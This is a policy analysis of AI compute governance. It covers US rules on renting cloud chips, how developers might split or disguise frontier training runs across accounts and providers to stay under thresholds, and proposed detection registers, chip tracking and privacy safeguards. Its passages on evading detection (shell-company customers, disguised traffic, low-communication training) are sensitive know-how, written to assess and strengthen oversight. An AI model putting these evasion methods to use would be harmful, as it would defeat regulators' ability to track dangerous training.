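The Bureau has an advantage over a bank regulator because it can cut off a data centre's supply of new chips. An operator that expects to replace its hardware every few years would risk its whole business by breaking the rules for one customer. The threat is weaker against a company set up to fulfil a single contract and then close.

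### What the United States would stop seeing

Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese access to American cloud computing. A provider that rents out chips keeps them, knows how much the customer is using, and can cut off access at any time, whereas exported chips can't be taken back and their new owner can combine them with others unobserved. If Chinese companies left for providers without American chips, the United States would lose both the sales and the information about their usage, and China would have more reason to develop its own hardware.

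For these reasons, the two researchers wanted to restrict large amounts of compute only for organisations on the Entity List, a US list of foreign companies and institutions that need special licences. The November rule applies to every company from the restricted countries, whatever its record. It is milder than a ban, though, because it exempts smaller rentals and lets companies apply for a licence.

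Supporters of the rule can reply that the information was of little use when nobody had to collect it. In 2023, as Egan and Heim themselves pointed out, American cloud companies did not have to verify their customers' identities. Licence applications may now give the government a clearer picture. The Bureau of Industry and Security also argues that the computing power is itself dangerous, because models trained or run on it could help develop weapons or carry out cyber-espionage.

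The rule's effect depends largely on what Chinese companies can use instead. They have a small share of the world's AI compute, so many would probably struggle to replace what they rent abroad. If so, the rule would slow them down for now. The loss of information would matter more as Chinese chips improved, because a company that had moved its training to China would have little reason to rent abroad again.

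### Objections from host countries

The November rule puts much of its burden on countries other than the United States and China. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. A Malaysian data centre may therefore need a licence for the same chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one.

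The Bureau also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Possible consequences include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system.

Egan and Heim wanted to start with diplomacy because they worried that if the United States acted alone, customers who valued privacy would move to countries with looser rules. Heim and colleagues added that foreign governments might hesitate to buy from American providers that had to monitor their customers. Both papers used banking as a model. The Group of Seven set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to agree on common standards against money laundering, and the task force publishes a list of countries that fail to meet them.

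A similar body for compute would take years to set up, whereas the November rule took effect at once. But threats can't easily replace cooperation in identifying customers. The Singapore company in the earlier example is registered with the government of Singapore, so American officials will probably need that government's help to find out who really controls it.

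## Splitting a training run across accounts and providers

A provider that has checked a customer's identity still knows only what that customer rents from it. A developer could train one model through several accounts or providers, so that no single bill or job record covered the whole run. Researchers use the term "compute structuring" for splitting or altering a job so that it stays under a threshold or escapes recognition.

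Splitting a run does not change a developer's duties in the EU or California, because both count all the compute used to train a model, however many jobs it took. But it removes outside evidence of the total, so the regulator has only the developer's own count. Splitting would be a bigger problem for a rule that required providers to report any single job above a limit, because every job would stay below it.

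### The banking precedent

The idea comes from banking. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, including several that add up to more than that in one day, according to *Notice to Customers* from FinCEN, the US Treasury agency that polices financial crime. Some customers evaded the rule by spreading their cash over several days or accounts. Egan and Heim note that this evasion grew after the Bank of Boston was fined in 1985.

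Federal law makes it a crime to split up cash transactions to avoid a report. FinCEN warns that the penalty is up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. According to FFIEC, the council of US bank supervisors, the offence covers splitting across any number of banks and days.

A bank's own duty is much narrower. FinCEN explains that a bank has to add up only one day's cash, and only when it knows that the transactions are by or for the same person. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* adds that a bank should not combine the transactions of separately incorporated businesses just because one person owns them all. Banks will therefore miss some split deposits, and enforcement relies on punishing the people who are caught.

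A compute law could create a similar offence, but prosecutors would have to prove why a developer split its run, and developers often split runs for ordinary reasons. Apertus, for example, was trained in a long chain of jobs because its cluster limited how long each job could run.

### In time, in parallel or in disguise

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) consider three forms of structuring and argue that regulators could catch it with data that compute providers mostly already have.

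The easiest way to split a run is into consecutive stages, because the training itself hardly changes. The developer trains for a while under one account, saves the partly trained model, and continues under another account or at another provider.

A developer can also split a run by having several accounts train copies of the model at the same time on different data. The copies have to exchange updates regularly, or they become separate models.

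Finally, a developer might disguise a training run by adding fake internet traffic to make it look like inference, or by imitating the memory use of a weather simulation.

Their method rests on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training.
2. Providers can record each job's chips, duration, network traffic and similar measurements without looking at code or data.
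3. Providers check who their customers are.
4. Providers share information about large jobs and their owners with each other or with a central body, using identifiers instead of names.
5. A developer wants to finish a frontier model within about 18 months.

Under the last assumption, Seferis and Fist aim to slow secret training rather than make it impossible. They consider a run safe enough if evading detection stretches it to three years or more, because other developers will have moved ahead by then.

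### Labelling each job

The provider first asks the customer what a job is for. If the customer says it is for training, the provider labels the job "training". Otherwise, the provider compares the job with three limits. The limits below are for a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| Measurement | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 10^24 | A hundredth of the threshold, because many jobs may add up |
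| Operations per second | About 10^18, or 1,070 H100s at peak speed | Below this speed, reaching 10^26 takes more than three years |
| Bandwidth between machines | The speed of modern links between AI chips | Ordinary large training runs need such links |

Seferis and Fist give the first number. The second follows from their rule that training a frontier model at the limit should take at least three to four years.

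A job is labelled "training" if it reaches all three limits, "potentially training" if it reaches one or two, and "non-training" if it reaches none. Seferis and Fist made the labels cautious because they would rather inspect a harmless job than miss a dangerous one.

### Adding the jobs up

A separate algorithm then takes all of a customer's suspicious jobs and looks for combinations that could be one run:

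1. It adds up jobs that ran one after another.
2. It adds up jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
3. It combines the two, to catch a run split both ways.

The algorithm marks a customer for inspection if any combination of the customer's jobs reaches the legal threshold in total operations, or if its average speed reaches the speed limit. It repeats this check for every period between the start of the customer's earliest job and the end of the latest.

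A regulator would set the limit on data exchange by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the number of updates needed to train it, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude as a safety margin.

### Fifty jobs at three providers

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP, a quarter more than California's threshold. It rents ten groups of 1,000 H100s for a year: four groups from provider A, four from B and two from C. Each group runs five 73-day jobs in a row. At 40% utilisation, each job performs 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so a rule that required reporting only for single jobs above 10^26 FLOP would miss all 50.

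The labelling algorithm does better. Every job is above 10^24 operations, so each is at least "potentially training". The result of the adding up then depends on which jobs the regulator knows to belong together:

| Jobs linked to one owner | FLOP | Chips at once | Above 10^26 FLOP? | Above the speed limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One job | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1,000 | No | No |
| One group's five jobs | 1.25 × 10^25 | 1,000 | No | No |
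| Provider C's 10 jobs | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2,000 | No | Yes |
| Provider A's 20 jobs | 5 × 10^25 | 4,000 | No | Yes |
| All 50 jobs | 1.25 × 10^26 | 10,000 | Yes | Yes |

If every job is linked, the total reaches 10^26 FLOP after nearly ten months, when most of the training is over. The speed limit is more useful because it can flag the run within days. Even provider C could flag the run on its own if it knew that its two groups had the same owner and were exchanging data.

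If ten companies with no visible connection rent the ten groups, none of them reaches either limit, because the algorithm adds up jobs by customer and now counts ten customers. The run would go undetected even if every number in the job records were correct.

Providers already have some ways to detect one customer posing as several, and Egan and Heim expect that most use them to stop people from evading their terms of service. Providers can compare payment details, internet addresses and devices, although Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of this information. Identifying a company's owners requires the fuller checks that banks use, and customers can evade those too by using shell companies.

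A record that tracked the model instead of the customer would avoid the problem. Petrie and colleagues proposed signed receipts that would do this, but no chip produces them yet.

### A label that fits almost every job

The bandwidth limit is the weakest part of the labelling. Nearly every machine in a modern AI cluster has fast links to the others, and a job needs to reach only one limit to be labelled "potentially training". Seferis and Fist do not specify whether a provider should measure the capacity of the links or the traffic on them. Measuring capacity would label even a student's ten-minute test on two machines as potential training. Measuring traffic would label fewer jobs, but it would miss small jobs that rarely exchange data.

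Measuring capacity is safer, but then the label excludes almost nothing, and the second algorithm adds up nearly everything a customer runs, including inference. The labelling algorithm also uses theoretical operations, which assume that chips always run at full speed. A company that answered chatbot questions on 4,096 H100s for a year would appear to use 1.3 × 10^26 operations without training anything.

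The speed limit would mark that company for inspection on the first day rather than after a year. In effect, the method selects every customer with more than about 1,070 H100s, which is not far above the 759 that the November US rule allows for restricted companies. A regulator could sensibly start with a list of these customers, but being on it is hardly evidence of structuring.

Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because few companies can afford to train a frontier model, which they estimate costs around $100 million. But at $2 per GPU-hour, 1,070 H100s cost only about $19 million a year. Many more companies would therefore face questions than could afford to train a frontier model.

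A classifier based on chip readings could remove most of the inference jobs before anyone added up the jobs. The method would then depend on providers spotting disguised training, and Rahman and Tajdari warn that the defence fails if they don't. The broad limits are harder to fool because, as Seferis and Fist argue, fake activity can only add to a job's operations and traffic, so it can't bring a large job below them. But those limits flag nearly everyone, so a regulator has to choose between them and a classifier that is easy to evade.

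### How many providers there are

The assumption of fewer than ten providers was already doubtful in 2024. Heim and colleagues named nine especially large operators: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, Meta, Apple, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Adding CoreWeave makes ten, and Crusoe, Nebius and others also rent out AI chips.

Seferis and Fist count the providers that can host a whole frontier run, and say that the exact number does not matter. Register software could indeed take reports from 50 companies as easily as from nine. But a developer that splits its run needs only providers that can host a part, which in the example took 125 machines. The more companies can supply that many, the more likely it is that one of them stays out of the register.

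Heim and colleagues thought the need for many providers would discourage developers from splitting a run. If a threshold is slightly above today's models and the next generation needs ten times as much compute, a developer must divide the run among more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each. It would be difficult to find that many providers with enough chips and to hide the arrangement from all of them.

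This approach works for a developer aiming far above the threshold, but a developer that wants 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP needs only two providers to stay below 10^26 at each. The approach also requires every provider to add up all of a customer's jobs instead of checking them one at a time.

### Who would keep the shared register

A shared register would need to list each large job's customer identifier, chip type and count, start and end times, and the amount of data exchanged with other sites. Slurm's records could supply most of this if the provider had set them up properly, but the traffic figures would come from the network.

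The identifier has to be the same at every provider. A customer's tax number is short enough that someone could guess it from its hash, so it would be better for whoever keeps the register to issue the identifiers.

Providers could run the register among themselves, and Seferis and Fist think some might do so voluntarily. But US antitrust law may restrict what competing providers can tell each other about their customers. Egan and Heim were somewhat encouraged by a statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that well-designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They wanted the two agencies to publish similar guidance for compute, and suggested that Congress could also pass a law to protect the providers.

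Egan and Heim also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Two providers could use it to find the customers they share. The basic method does not add up those customers' compute, so the providers would still have to exchange figures for each match.

If each provider reported only to a government, competitors would not need to see each other's data. The new unit that Egan and Heim proposed for the US Commerce Department would be an obvious place to keep a register of these reports. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so the register would cover much of the market, but a developer could still place part of its run with a Chinese provider.

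Seferis and Fist regard getting the United States, the EU and China to cooperate as the main obstacle. For allied countries, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report to the government of the customer's country, which would pass some of the information to the US government. Other countries might find that easier to accept, but if a run were split between customers in two countries, the two governments would detect it only if they compared their records.

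The November US rule on remote access shows the limits of a law without a register. It counts linked data centres together, but a restricted company could still rent 750 H100s from each of five unrelated data centres, 3,750 in all, without putting any of them over the limit. If the company connected the five sites for one training run, they might count as linked, since the definition Morrison Foerster describe includes digital links, but each operator would know only about its own 750 chips.

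### Training with fewer exchanges

Parallel splitting used to be impractical because the copies had to exchange so much data after every step. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo make these exchanges much less frequent. Every site starts with the same copy of the model, trains it on different data for perhaps 500 steps, and then calculates how much each parameter has changed. The sites average these changes, apply the result to the shared model, and continue from the new version.

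However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and their average may be worse than a model trained in one place. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this loss of quality as the method's central limitation, but also cites evidence that DiLoCo can match ordinary training for the same compute.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, explain why this makes splitting harder to detect. A provider might still notice how much data a customer sends out and which addresses it goes to. But these transfers can be infrequent. When volunteers in several countries trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet, their machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A developer could also vary the interval so that the traffic has no regular pattern. Kryś and colleagues expect detection to be difficult without information from the other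 providers.

Seferis and Fist reply that even a thousandth of the normal traffic is a lot for a frontier model. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would send 810 gigabytes in each exchange. One exchange every 38 minutes would add up to about 30 terabytes a day from each site. They also argue that a normal training run has little reason to exchange data with the outside world, so any job that resembles training and exchanges data externally is suspicious.

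The volume argument is sound for now, but further reductions in training traffic could undermine it. If the regulator sets the limit on data exchange a thousand times below a training run's normal traffic, a 500-fold reduction brings traffic down to twice the limit, and compressing the updates could bring it under. Lowering the limit would catch more customers who were only copying files or making backups.

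Some developers already train a single model across several sites, so the claim that training has no reason to communicate with other sites is out of date. According to Kryś and colleagues, OpenAI and Google used several data centres to train GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, and local electricity shortages will push more developers to do the same. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of DiLoCo developed at Google to keep a run going when some of its hardware fails. As more developers adopt such methods for ordinary reasons, traffic between training sites will become weaker evidence that someone is evading a rule.

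Seferis and Fist also doubted that the method would work at large scale, since the experiments they knew of involved models of up to a billion parameters. Startups have since trained 10-billion-parameter models, though Kryś and colleagues note that these did worse on tests than others of similar size. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists the training of a 72-billion-parameter model as the largest published run based on DiLoCo. That run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. It is still reasonable to doubt that the method would work for frontier models, but it has become less so each year.

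Seferis and Fist admit that their method fails if the parts of a run need almost no communication. Some models consist of many "experts", only a few of which process each token. If developers could train the experts separately and join them at the end, the traffic would not show that the jobs belonged together. Researchers have tried this only on a small scale. Seferis and Fist think regulators might need attestation from the chips themselves if it worked for frontier models.

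*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a broader objection from Mueller, who argues that AI compute is just distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over all computers. The survey takes this seriously and warns that large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade. Kryś and colleagues answer that low-communication training changes where the chips can be, but not how many a developer needs. A frontier run would still take thousands of expensive processors, which leave traces other than network traffic.

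### Looking for chips, money and people

A developer that wants to avoid cloud providers could buy its own chips and spread them over many small sites. Rahman concluded that a determined developer could exceed the existing compute thresholds this way, though at a considerably higher cost than in one data centre. This conclusion relies on a simulation that goes far beyond the published experiments.

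Rahman also rated possible countermeasures. The ratings are his own judgement, since no government has tried these measures against split training runs.

| Countermeasure | Against companies | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit on unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
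| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

A chip register would record who owns each advanced chip and when it changes hands or goes out of use. It is a natural answer to split runs because they are less efficient and so need more chips. The chips could also help confirm their locations. A trusted server would send a chip a challenge and time the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second can't be more than 150 kilometres away. If thousands of chips stopped replying, the authorities would know that something was wrong.

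Existing chips can't do this without suitable firmware, so a developer could use older, untracked ones for years. A chip register also shows who owns a chip but not which customer is using it. In the example of the 50 jobs, all 10,000 chips would be at their registered locations, in the data centres of three law-abiding providers. To catch that developer, a regulator would also need the register of customers.

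Lowering the size at which clusters must be reported would make small sites visible. President Biden's order required reports only from clusters equivalent to about 100,000 H100s or more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, has proposed registering every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the number in two ordinary AI servers.

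MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a gap in that proposal. Each site in a split run usually has to hold a whole copy of the model, so memory matters as much as speed, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. MIRI therefore added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. With that limit, a developer would need about five times as many sites. MIRI wrote in April that the change would nearly double the cost of a secret run. A month later, Rahman's paper on the same research put the increase at roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

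A limit this low makes sense only under an agreement as strict as the one MIRI wants. At about $25,000 per H100, it would apply to any university or start-up that spent more than $400,000 on chips. That would create too much paperwork to justify for the EU's or California's thresholds, which cover a handful of developers.

Financial records may be the best way to connect the accounts. The 10,000 H100s in the example would cost about $175 million for the year. If ten companies with different names and directors rent the chips with money from one source, an investigator can trace that money from the providers' invoices to the developer, even though the job records show ten unrelated customers. Rahman also suggests audits of organisations suspected of hiding purchases, and expects spending on this scale to be easy to detect when a private company does it in a market economy.

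A hidden network of hundreds of sites also needs staff to buy, install and repair the machines, and any of them could report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Rahman says the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export rules. It would not cover unauthorised training, so Rahman proposes a parallel programme for that.

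Rewards for whistleblowers would work differently against a developer that rents its chips, because only the developer's own staff could report the scheme. The providers' technicians would maintain the machines without knowing that the accounts belonged together. A few engineers might be enough to run the scheme, but someone would also have to set up the companies, sign the contracts and move the money.

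Inspectors could then follow up a tip or a suspicious payment with a short-notice inspection. The United States and Russia allowed each other 18 such inspections a year at their nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022. Evidence from one site might lead inspectors to the rest of a network, but they would have to visit several sites at once. Inspecting only one would warn the developer, who could clear out the others, and newer training methods can keep a run going after it loses some of its machines.

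## Privacy, trade secrets and misuse of monitoring

To catch a training run split between providers, the providers would have to pool records about their largest customers. These records contain no code or training data, but a competitor or a foreign intelligence agency could still learn a lot from them.

### What a rival could learn from five lines

Suppose that a competitor gets hold of part of a developer's Slurm log on 10 June. All the entries are invented.

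| Job name | User | Chips | Start | End | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heron-v1 | rmoss | 8,192 H100 | 10 March | 24 March | CANCELLED |
| heron-v2 | rmoss | 8,192 H100 | 26 March | 14 May | COMPLETED |
| gb300-accept | infra | 576 GB300 | 6 May | 8 May | COMPLETED |
| heron-v2-rl | tlind | 2,048 H100 | 15 May | 5 June | COMPLETED |
| heron-v2-redteam | ext-halden | 256 H100 | 6 June | – | RUNNING |

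The main run, heron-v2, occupied its chips for 49 days, or 9.6 million GPU-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer used as much data per parameter as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, the model has around 240 billion parameters. This estimate could be far off, especially if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, but it is still much more informative than having no estimate.

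The log also shows that someone cancelled heron-v1 after two weeks, apparently because it had failed, and the next job's name suggests that the developer started again. At $2 per GPU-hour, the abandoned run cost about $5.5 million. The developer has tested 576 newer chips, so its next model will probably run on those. An outside firm called Halden seems to be looking for dangerous behaviour in the finished model, which suggests that a launch is close. A recruiter could probably work out who rmoss and tlind are.

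Telemetry would supply some of the missing information. Readings would replace the 40% guess at utilisation and show how well the developer's engineers keep their chips busy, which is a trade secret. Tang and colleagues could usually identify the type of neural network a job was training. Other researchers have reconstructed a network's design from a chip's electromagnetic emissions. Even Heim and colleagues, who want providers to classify large jobs, acknowledge that some of these readings could expose details of a customer's data.

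A regulator checking heron-v2 against a compute threshold needs only the developer's identity, the chip type and count, and the hours it ran. The provider could remove job and user names before reporting. That would protect the staff but make it harder to recognise several jobs as parts of one run.

### Confidentiality and contracts

Cloud companies objected strongly when the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 that they report foreign customers who trained large models. The US-China Business Council argued that providers generally can't see their customers' models and that customers would be very unlikely to hand over confidential training details. It added that law and contracts limit what providers may collect and disclose. The trade body CCIA (2024) wrote in a joint letter with other industry groups that providers do not readily have information about customers' training or cybersecurity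 practices. The i2Coalition, which represents internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about the proposal.

Microsoft objected more narrowly, asking Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and concentrate on the most useful data (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*).

These objections are much stronger against a duty to report how a customer trained its model than against a duty to report how many chips it used and for how long. The provider needs those figures to bill the customer. Heim and colleagues found that providers already share some customer records with other companies to prevent fraud, assess credit risk and market their services. A contract that permits this could also permit a report to a regulator, and a law could override a contract that did not allow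 it.

Telemetry is harder to reconcile with privacy. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) notes that providers generally say they do not monitor customers' workloads, partly to protect privacy, although they have the technical ability to do so. A provider that classified jobs from chip readings would break that promise, even if it never looked at any code. It could limit the damage by classifying only the largest jobs and telling those customers in advance.

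### Government access to the records

American cloud providers might not be allowed to send the government automatic reports about their customers. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer computing or storage to the public from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. There are a few exceptions, such as emergencies and customer consent.

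The 2024 proposal would have required providers to report a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and training run within 15 days, without any such order. In *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, Salgado and Litt (2024) pointed out that neither a regulation nor an executive order can override a statute, and that the proposal did not mention the conflict. Salgado had directed Google's law enforcement and information security work, and Litt had been the top lawyer for the US intelligence director.

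The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) made the same objection, though it supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers. It also warned that the proposal's wording was so vague that it might cover almost any large model. A FLOP threshold would fix the vagueness, but only Congress could add an exception to the Act.

Without an exception, a regulator could require the developer to report its compute total, as the EU does, and subpoena the provider's records if it doubted the figure. This would be slower than automatic reporting, but the government would need a reason for each request. The Act would not protect the records of a company that trains on its own chips, because it does not offer a service to the public.

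Foreign customers have less protection. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US intelligence agencies require American cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners believed to be abroad. The section lapsed on 12 June 2026, but *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection has continued because a court approved a one-year certification in March. SC Media reports that the certification allows collection through March 2027.

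The government wants Congress to restore the section. Guariglia (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*, argues that Congress should not do so through legislation it has to pass anyway.

Part of the dispute concerns data centres. In 2024 Congress widened the definition of the companies that must comply, and critics warned that it could now include coffee shops and landlords. CyberScoop writes that the change was reportedly aimed at data centres, though the government has not formally disclosed this. The privacy group EPIC wants Congress to revise the definition.

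Tan suggests that Section 702, an American surveillance law, could let American agencies see Chinese developers' progress through the cloud services they use, and thinks this is probably why Chinese companies prefer to rent chips outside the United States. A list of jobs might not count as a communication under that law, however. Customers of Chinese providers have a similar worry, because a 2017 law requires Chinese companies to assist with intelligence work when told to. A rule that made providers keep more detailed logs would give agencies in both countries more data to request.

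In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people more than companies, so Heim and colleagues expect it to place few limits on reports about a company's computing. But the GDPR still applies to data about individuals, such as rmoss, tlind and the directors named in a customer identity file.

CDT objected that the 2024 proposal would have made providers keep foreign customers' payment details and internet addresses for two years after an account closed. The GDPR often requires companies to delete personal data they no longer use. Sending the data to the US government could cause further legal problems, since the EU's highest court has struck down two successive agreements on data transfers to the United States for failing to protect Europeans' privacy.

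Providers could avoid much of this conflict by deleting personal data early. CDT wanted providers to destroy the documents that proved a customer was American as soon as they had checked them. A provider could do the same for other customers, keeping only the company's name, the result of the check and the date. The provider would then have no passports to give an intelligence agency, or an investigator who later suspected the customer was a shell company.

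### A register worth stealing

A central register would put the records of competing developers in one place. The Global Network Initiative warned in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) that large stores of customer data attract both government orders and cyberattacks. ITIF also objected, in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), that creating and sharing customer information would bring new privacy risks.

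If a register of frontier training runs listed locations, thieves could use it to find out which data centre held a nearly finished model. A dishonest official could also use the register to trade shares, because a failed run at Google or Meta might appear there before investors heard about it.

CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) warned that foreign governments might copy the American rule and use it to target dissidents, journalists and human rights workers. This is a serious objection to a rule that makes providers identify all their customers, but a much weaker one to a rule that starts at frontier scale, because few people in these groups rent as many as 8,192 chips.

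A register limited to frontier runs might need only a few dozen entries a year, and the regulator could keep it on a computer with no internet connection. The detailed logs would stay with the providers. Thieves already have a good reason to attack the providers, whose machines hold the models themselves.

### Sending less to the regulator

The simplest way to protect customers is to report only those above a threshold. The provider adds up each customer's GPU-hours on its own systems and sends nothing until the total reaches, say, 2.8 million H100-hours. That is the minimum needed to perform 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit format. The developer in the invented log would reach that total on the first day of heron-v2, because the cancelled run had already used 2.75 million H100-hours.

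The report still reveals roughly how fast the developer is working. The absence of a report also suggests that a developer has not yet done that much computing with the provider. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could instead report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Most customers would then not be reported, but every report would be an accusation, and the provider would have to decide when to make one.

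A register can replace developers' names with random codes. A separate office, perhaps attached to a court, would give each developer a code, such as K-4471, and keep the list that matches codes to companies. Providers would file their reports under these codes, and the office would reveal a developer's name only if the total reported under its code passed the legal threshold.

Replacing company names with codes hides little when so few companies train frontier models. If K-4471 finishes a huge run in May and only one company releases a large new model in July, an analyst can guess who K-4471 is and link everything else filed under that code to the same company. Changing the codes every month would limit the damage, but the office would have to combine the records of any run that lasted longer than a month. Heim and colleagues also warn that any anonymization of personal data must be strong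 enough to meet the GDPR.

Providers can use cryptography to add up a customer's computing without showing each other their figures. Suppose A, B and C have rented the same developer 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0 million GPU-hours. In units of 100,000, their figures are 30, 25 and 20. They agree to keep only the last two digits of every sum, so that 130 becomes 30. Each provider then splits its figure into three random-looking parts, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

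| | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C | Sum | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 62 | 91 | 77 | 230 | 30 |
| Provider B | 14 | 48 | 63 | 125 | 25 |
| Provider C | 85 | 9 | 26 | 120 | 20 |

A now holds 62, 14 and 85, which add up to 161, so it announces the last two digits, 61. B announces 48 and C announces 66. The three announced numbers add up to 175, and the last two digits give the correct total of 75, or 7.5 million GPU-hours. A real system would use much larger numbers.

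No provider has seen another's figure, and a provider that doesn't serve the developer can take part by entering zero. But everyone learns the total, so if only two providers take part, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. With three, any two could work together to find the third's. The method also cannot detect a false entry. If B entered 5 instead of 25, the total would be 55 and nothing would look wrong.

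Protected hardware can hide even the total:

1. The developer, the provider and the regulator agree on a short program that answers one question, such as whether a run has passed 10^25 FLOP.
2. The program runs in a part of a processor whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. Attestation shows all three parties that it is the agreed program.
3. The provider sends in the job records and the developer sends in its utilisation figures, both encrypted.
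4. The program gives the regulator a signed yes or no, then erases the data.

Heim and colleagues hope that such techniques could prevent governments from forcing providers to hand over sensitive data, because the providers couldn't read it. In this example, the techniques would protect the developer's utilisation figures but not the job records, which the provider had from the start.

Repeated questions can also reveal more than a single answer would. A regulator that asks every day will learn when the run passed the threshold. If it can choose a different threshold each time, each answer can halve the possible range of the total, so ten answers can narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. The three parties therefore have to agree on the number of questions as well as on the program. They also have to trust the processor's maker, and a security flaw in the chip could expose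 all the data it is meant to protect.

### The case for open telemetry

Some cluster operators could publish their monitoring readings instead of protecting them. Researchers need labelled readings from large training runs, since their biggest tests of workload classification on real hardware used eight chips at a time. Frontier developers are unlikely to share such data, but a publicly funded project with large runs could. The Apertus team, for example, trained on up to 4,096 chips and has released its model and training data, so publishing its readings would reveal few further secrets.

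There are precedents besides MIT's monitoring logs. Heim and colleagues point to public data sets from Google's and Alibaba's clusters. The EU already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their installed power, energy use and data traffic.

Satellite navigation shows what outsiders can do with open signals. When the EU's Galileo system failed for about a week in July 2019, officials said very little. Within about two months, volunteers had built Galmon, a network of receivers that tracks the satellites and publicly flags faults. They could do this because the satellites broadcast to everyone and the EU publishes the signal format. Chip readings, by contrast, stay inside the data centre unless the operator releases them. An operator might also falsify the readings, whereas Galileo's operators were not trying to fool anyone.

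Open data would also let people outside the provider and the government agency test whether the monitoring classifier wrongly flags ordinary work. But publication would help developers evade the monitoring too, because they can disguise their training better if they know how the classifier works.

Voluntary publication would mostly attract operators whom nobody suspects. A frontier company might also publish a few harmless readings and cite them to argue against inspections. Operators of public clusters would have to remove staff names and other users' confidential jobs before publishing. For commercial runs, delaying publication by a year would keep launch dates secret, but the readings could still reveal engineering methods.

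### Who holds the switch

Better design can address much of the confidentiality objection and reduce the harm from a leak, but it cannot change surveillance law or limit the power to stop a job. Whoever decides which runs may continue could use that power for purposes unrelated to safety.

US rules on who may have advanced chips have changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. As Morrison Foerster explains, the administration formally removed most of the rule in November 2026, in the same document that introduced the limits on renting to Chinese companies. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore face new restrictions without changing its business.

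Tan describes how the United States has used export controls in trade negotiations, securing continued access to Chinese rare earth minerals partly by suspending newly expanded controls. Tan adds that a legal power to restrict cloud computing could help the US government win concessions even if the government never used that power. A developer could then lose access to the chips it uses because of an unrelated trade dispute, such as one over rare earth magnets.

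A dominant supplier could abuse the same power. Google and Amazon supply most of Anthropic's compute while building competing models. A law requiring them to monitor their customers would give them an official reason to study a rival's runs. If it also required them to enforce a cap, they could delay a competitor under the pretext of compliance. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of regulation could also keep smaller companies out and strengthen the largest cloud providers. They suggest limiting the closest partnerships between providers and developers, and point to rules in other industries that restrict how a platform's owner may compete on it.

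The best answer to this objection is that providers can already cut off customers under their terms of service. A law could restrict that power by listing the permitted reasons for a stop, requiring a written explanation and allowing a quick appeal. It could also require providers to separate the staff who see customers' records from those who build the provider's own models. A well-written law might therefore give developers more protection from their providers than they have today.

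These protections would help a foreign developer less, because it has no vote in the country that controls the switch and might have little chance of winning an appeal there. Its surest protection is to buy chips from another country. Tan warns that restrictions could push data centres in Southeast Asia towards Chinese chips, and an American limit on computing would then cover fewer of the world's clusters.
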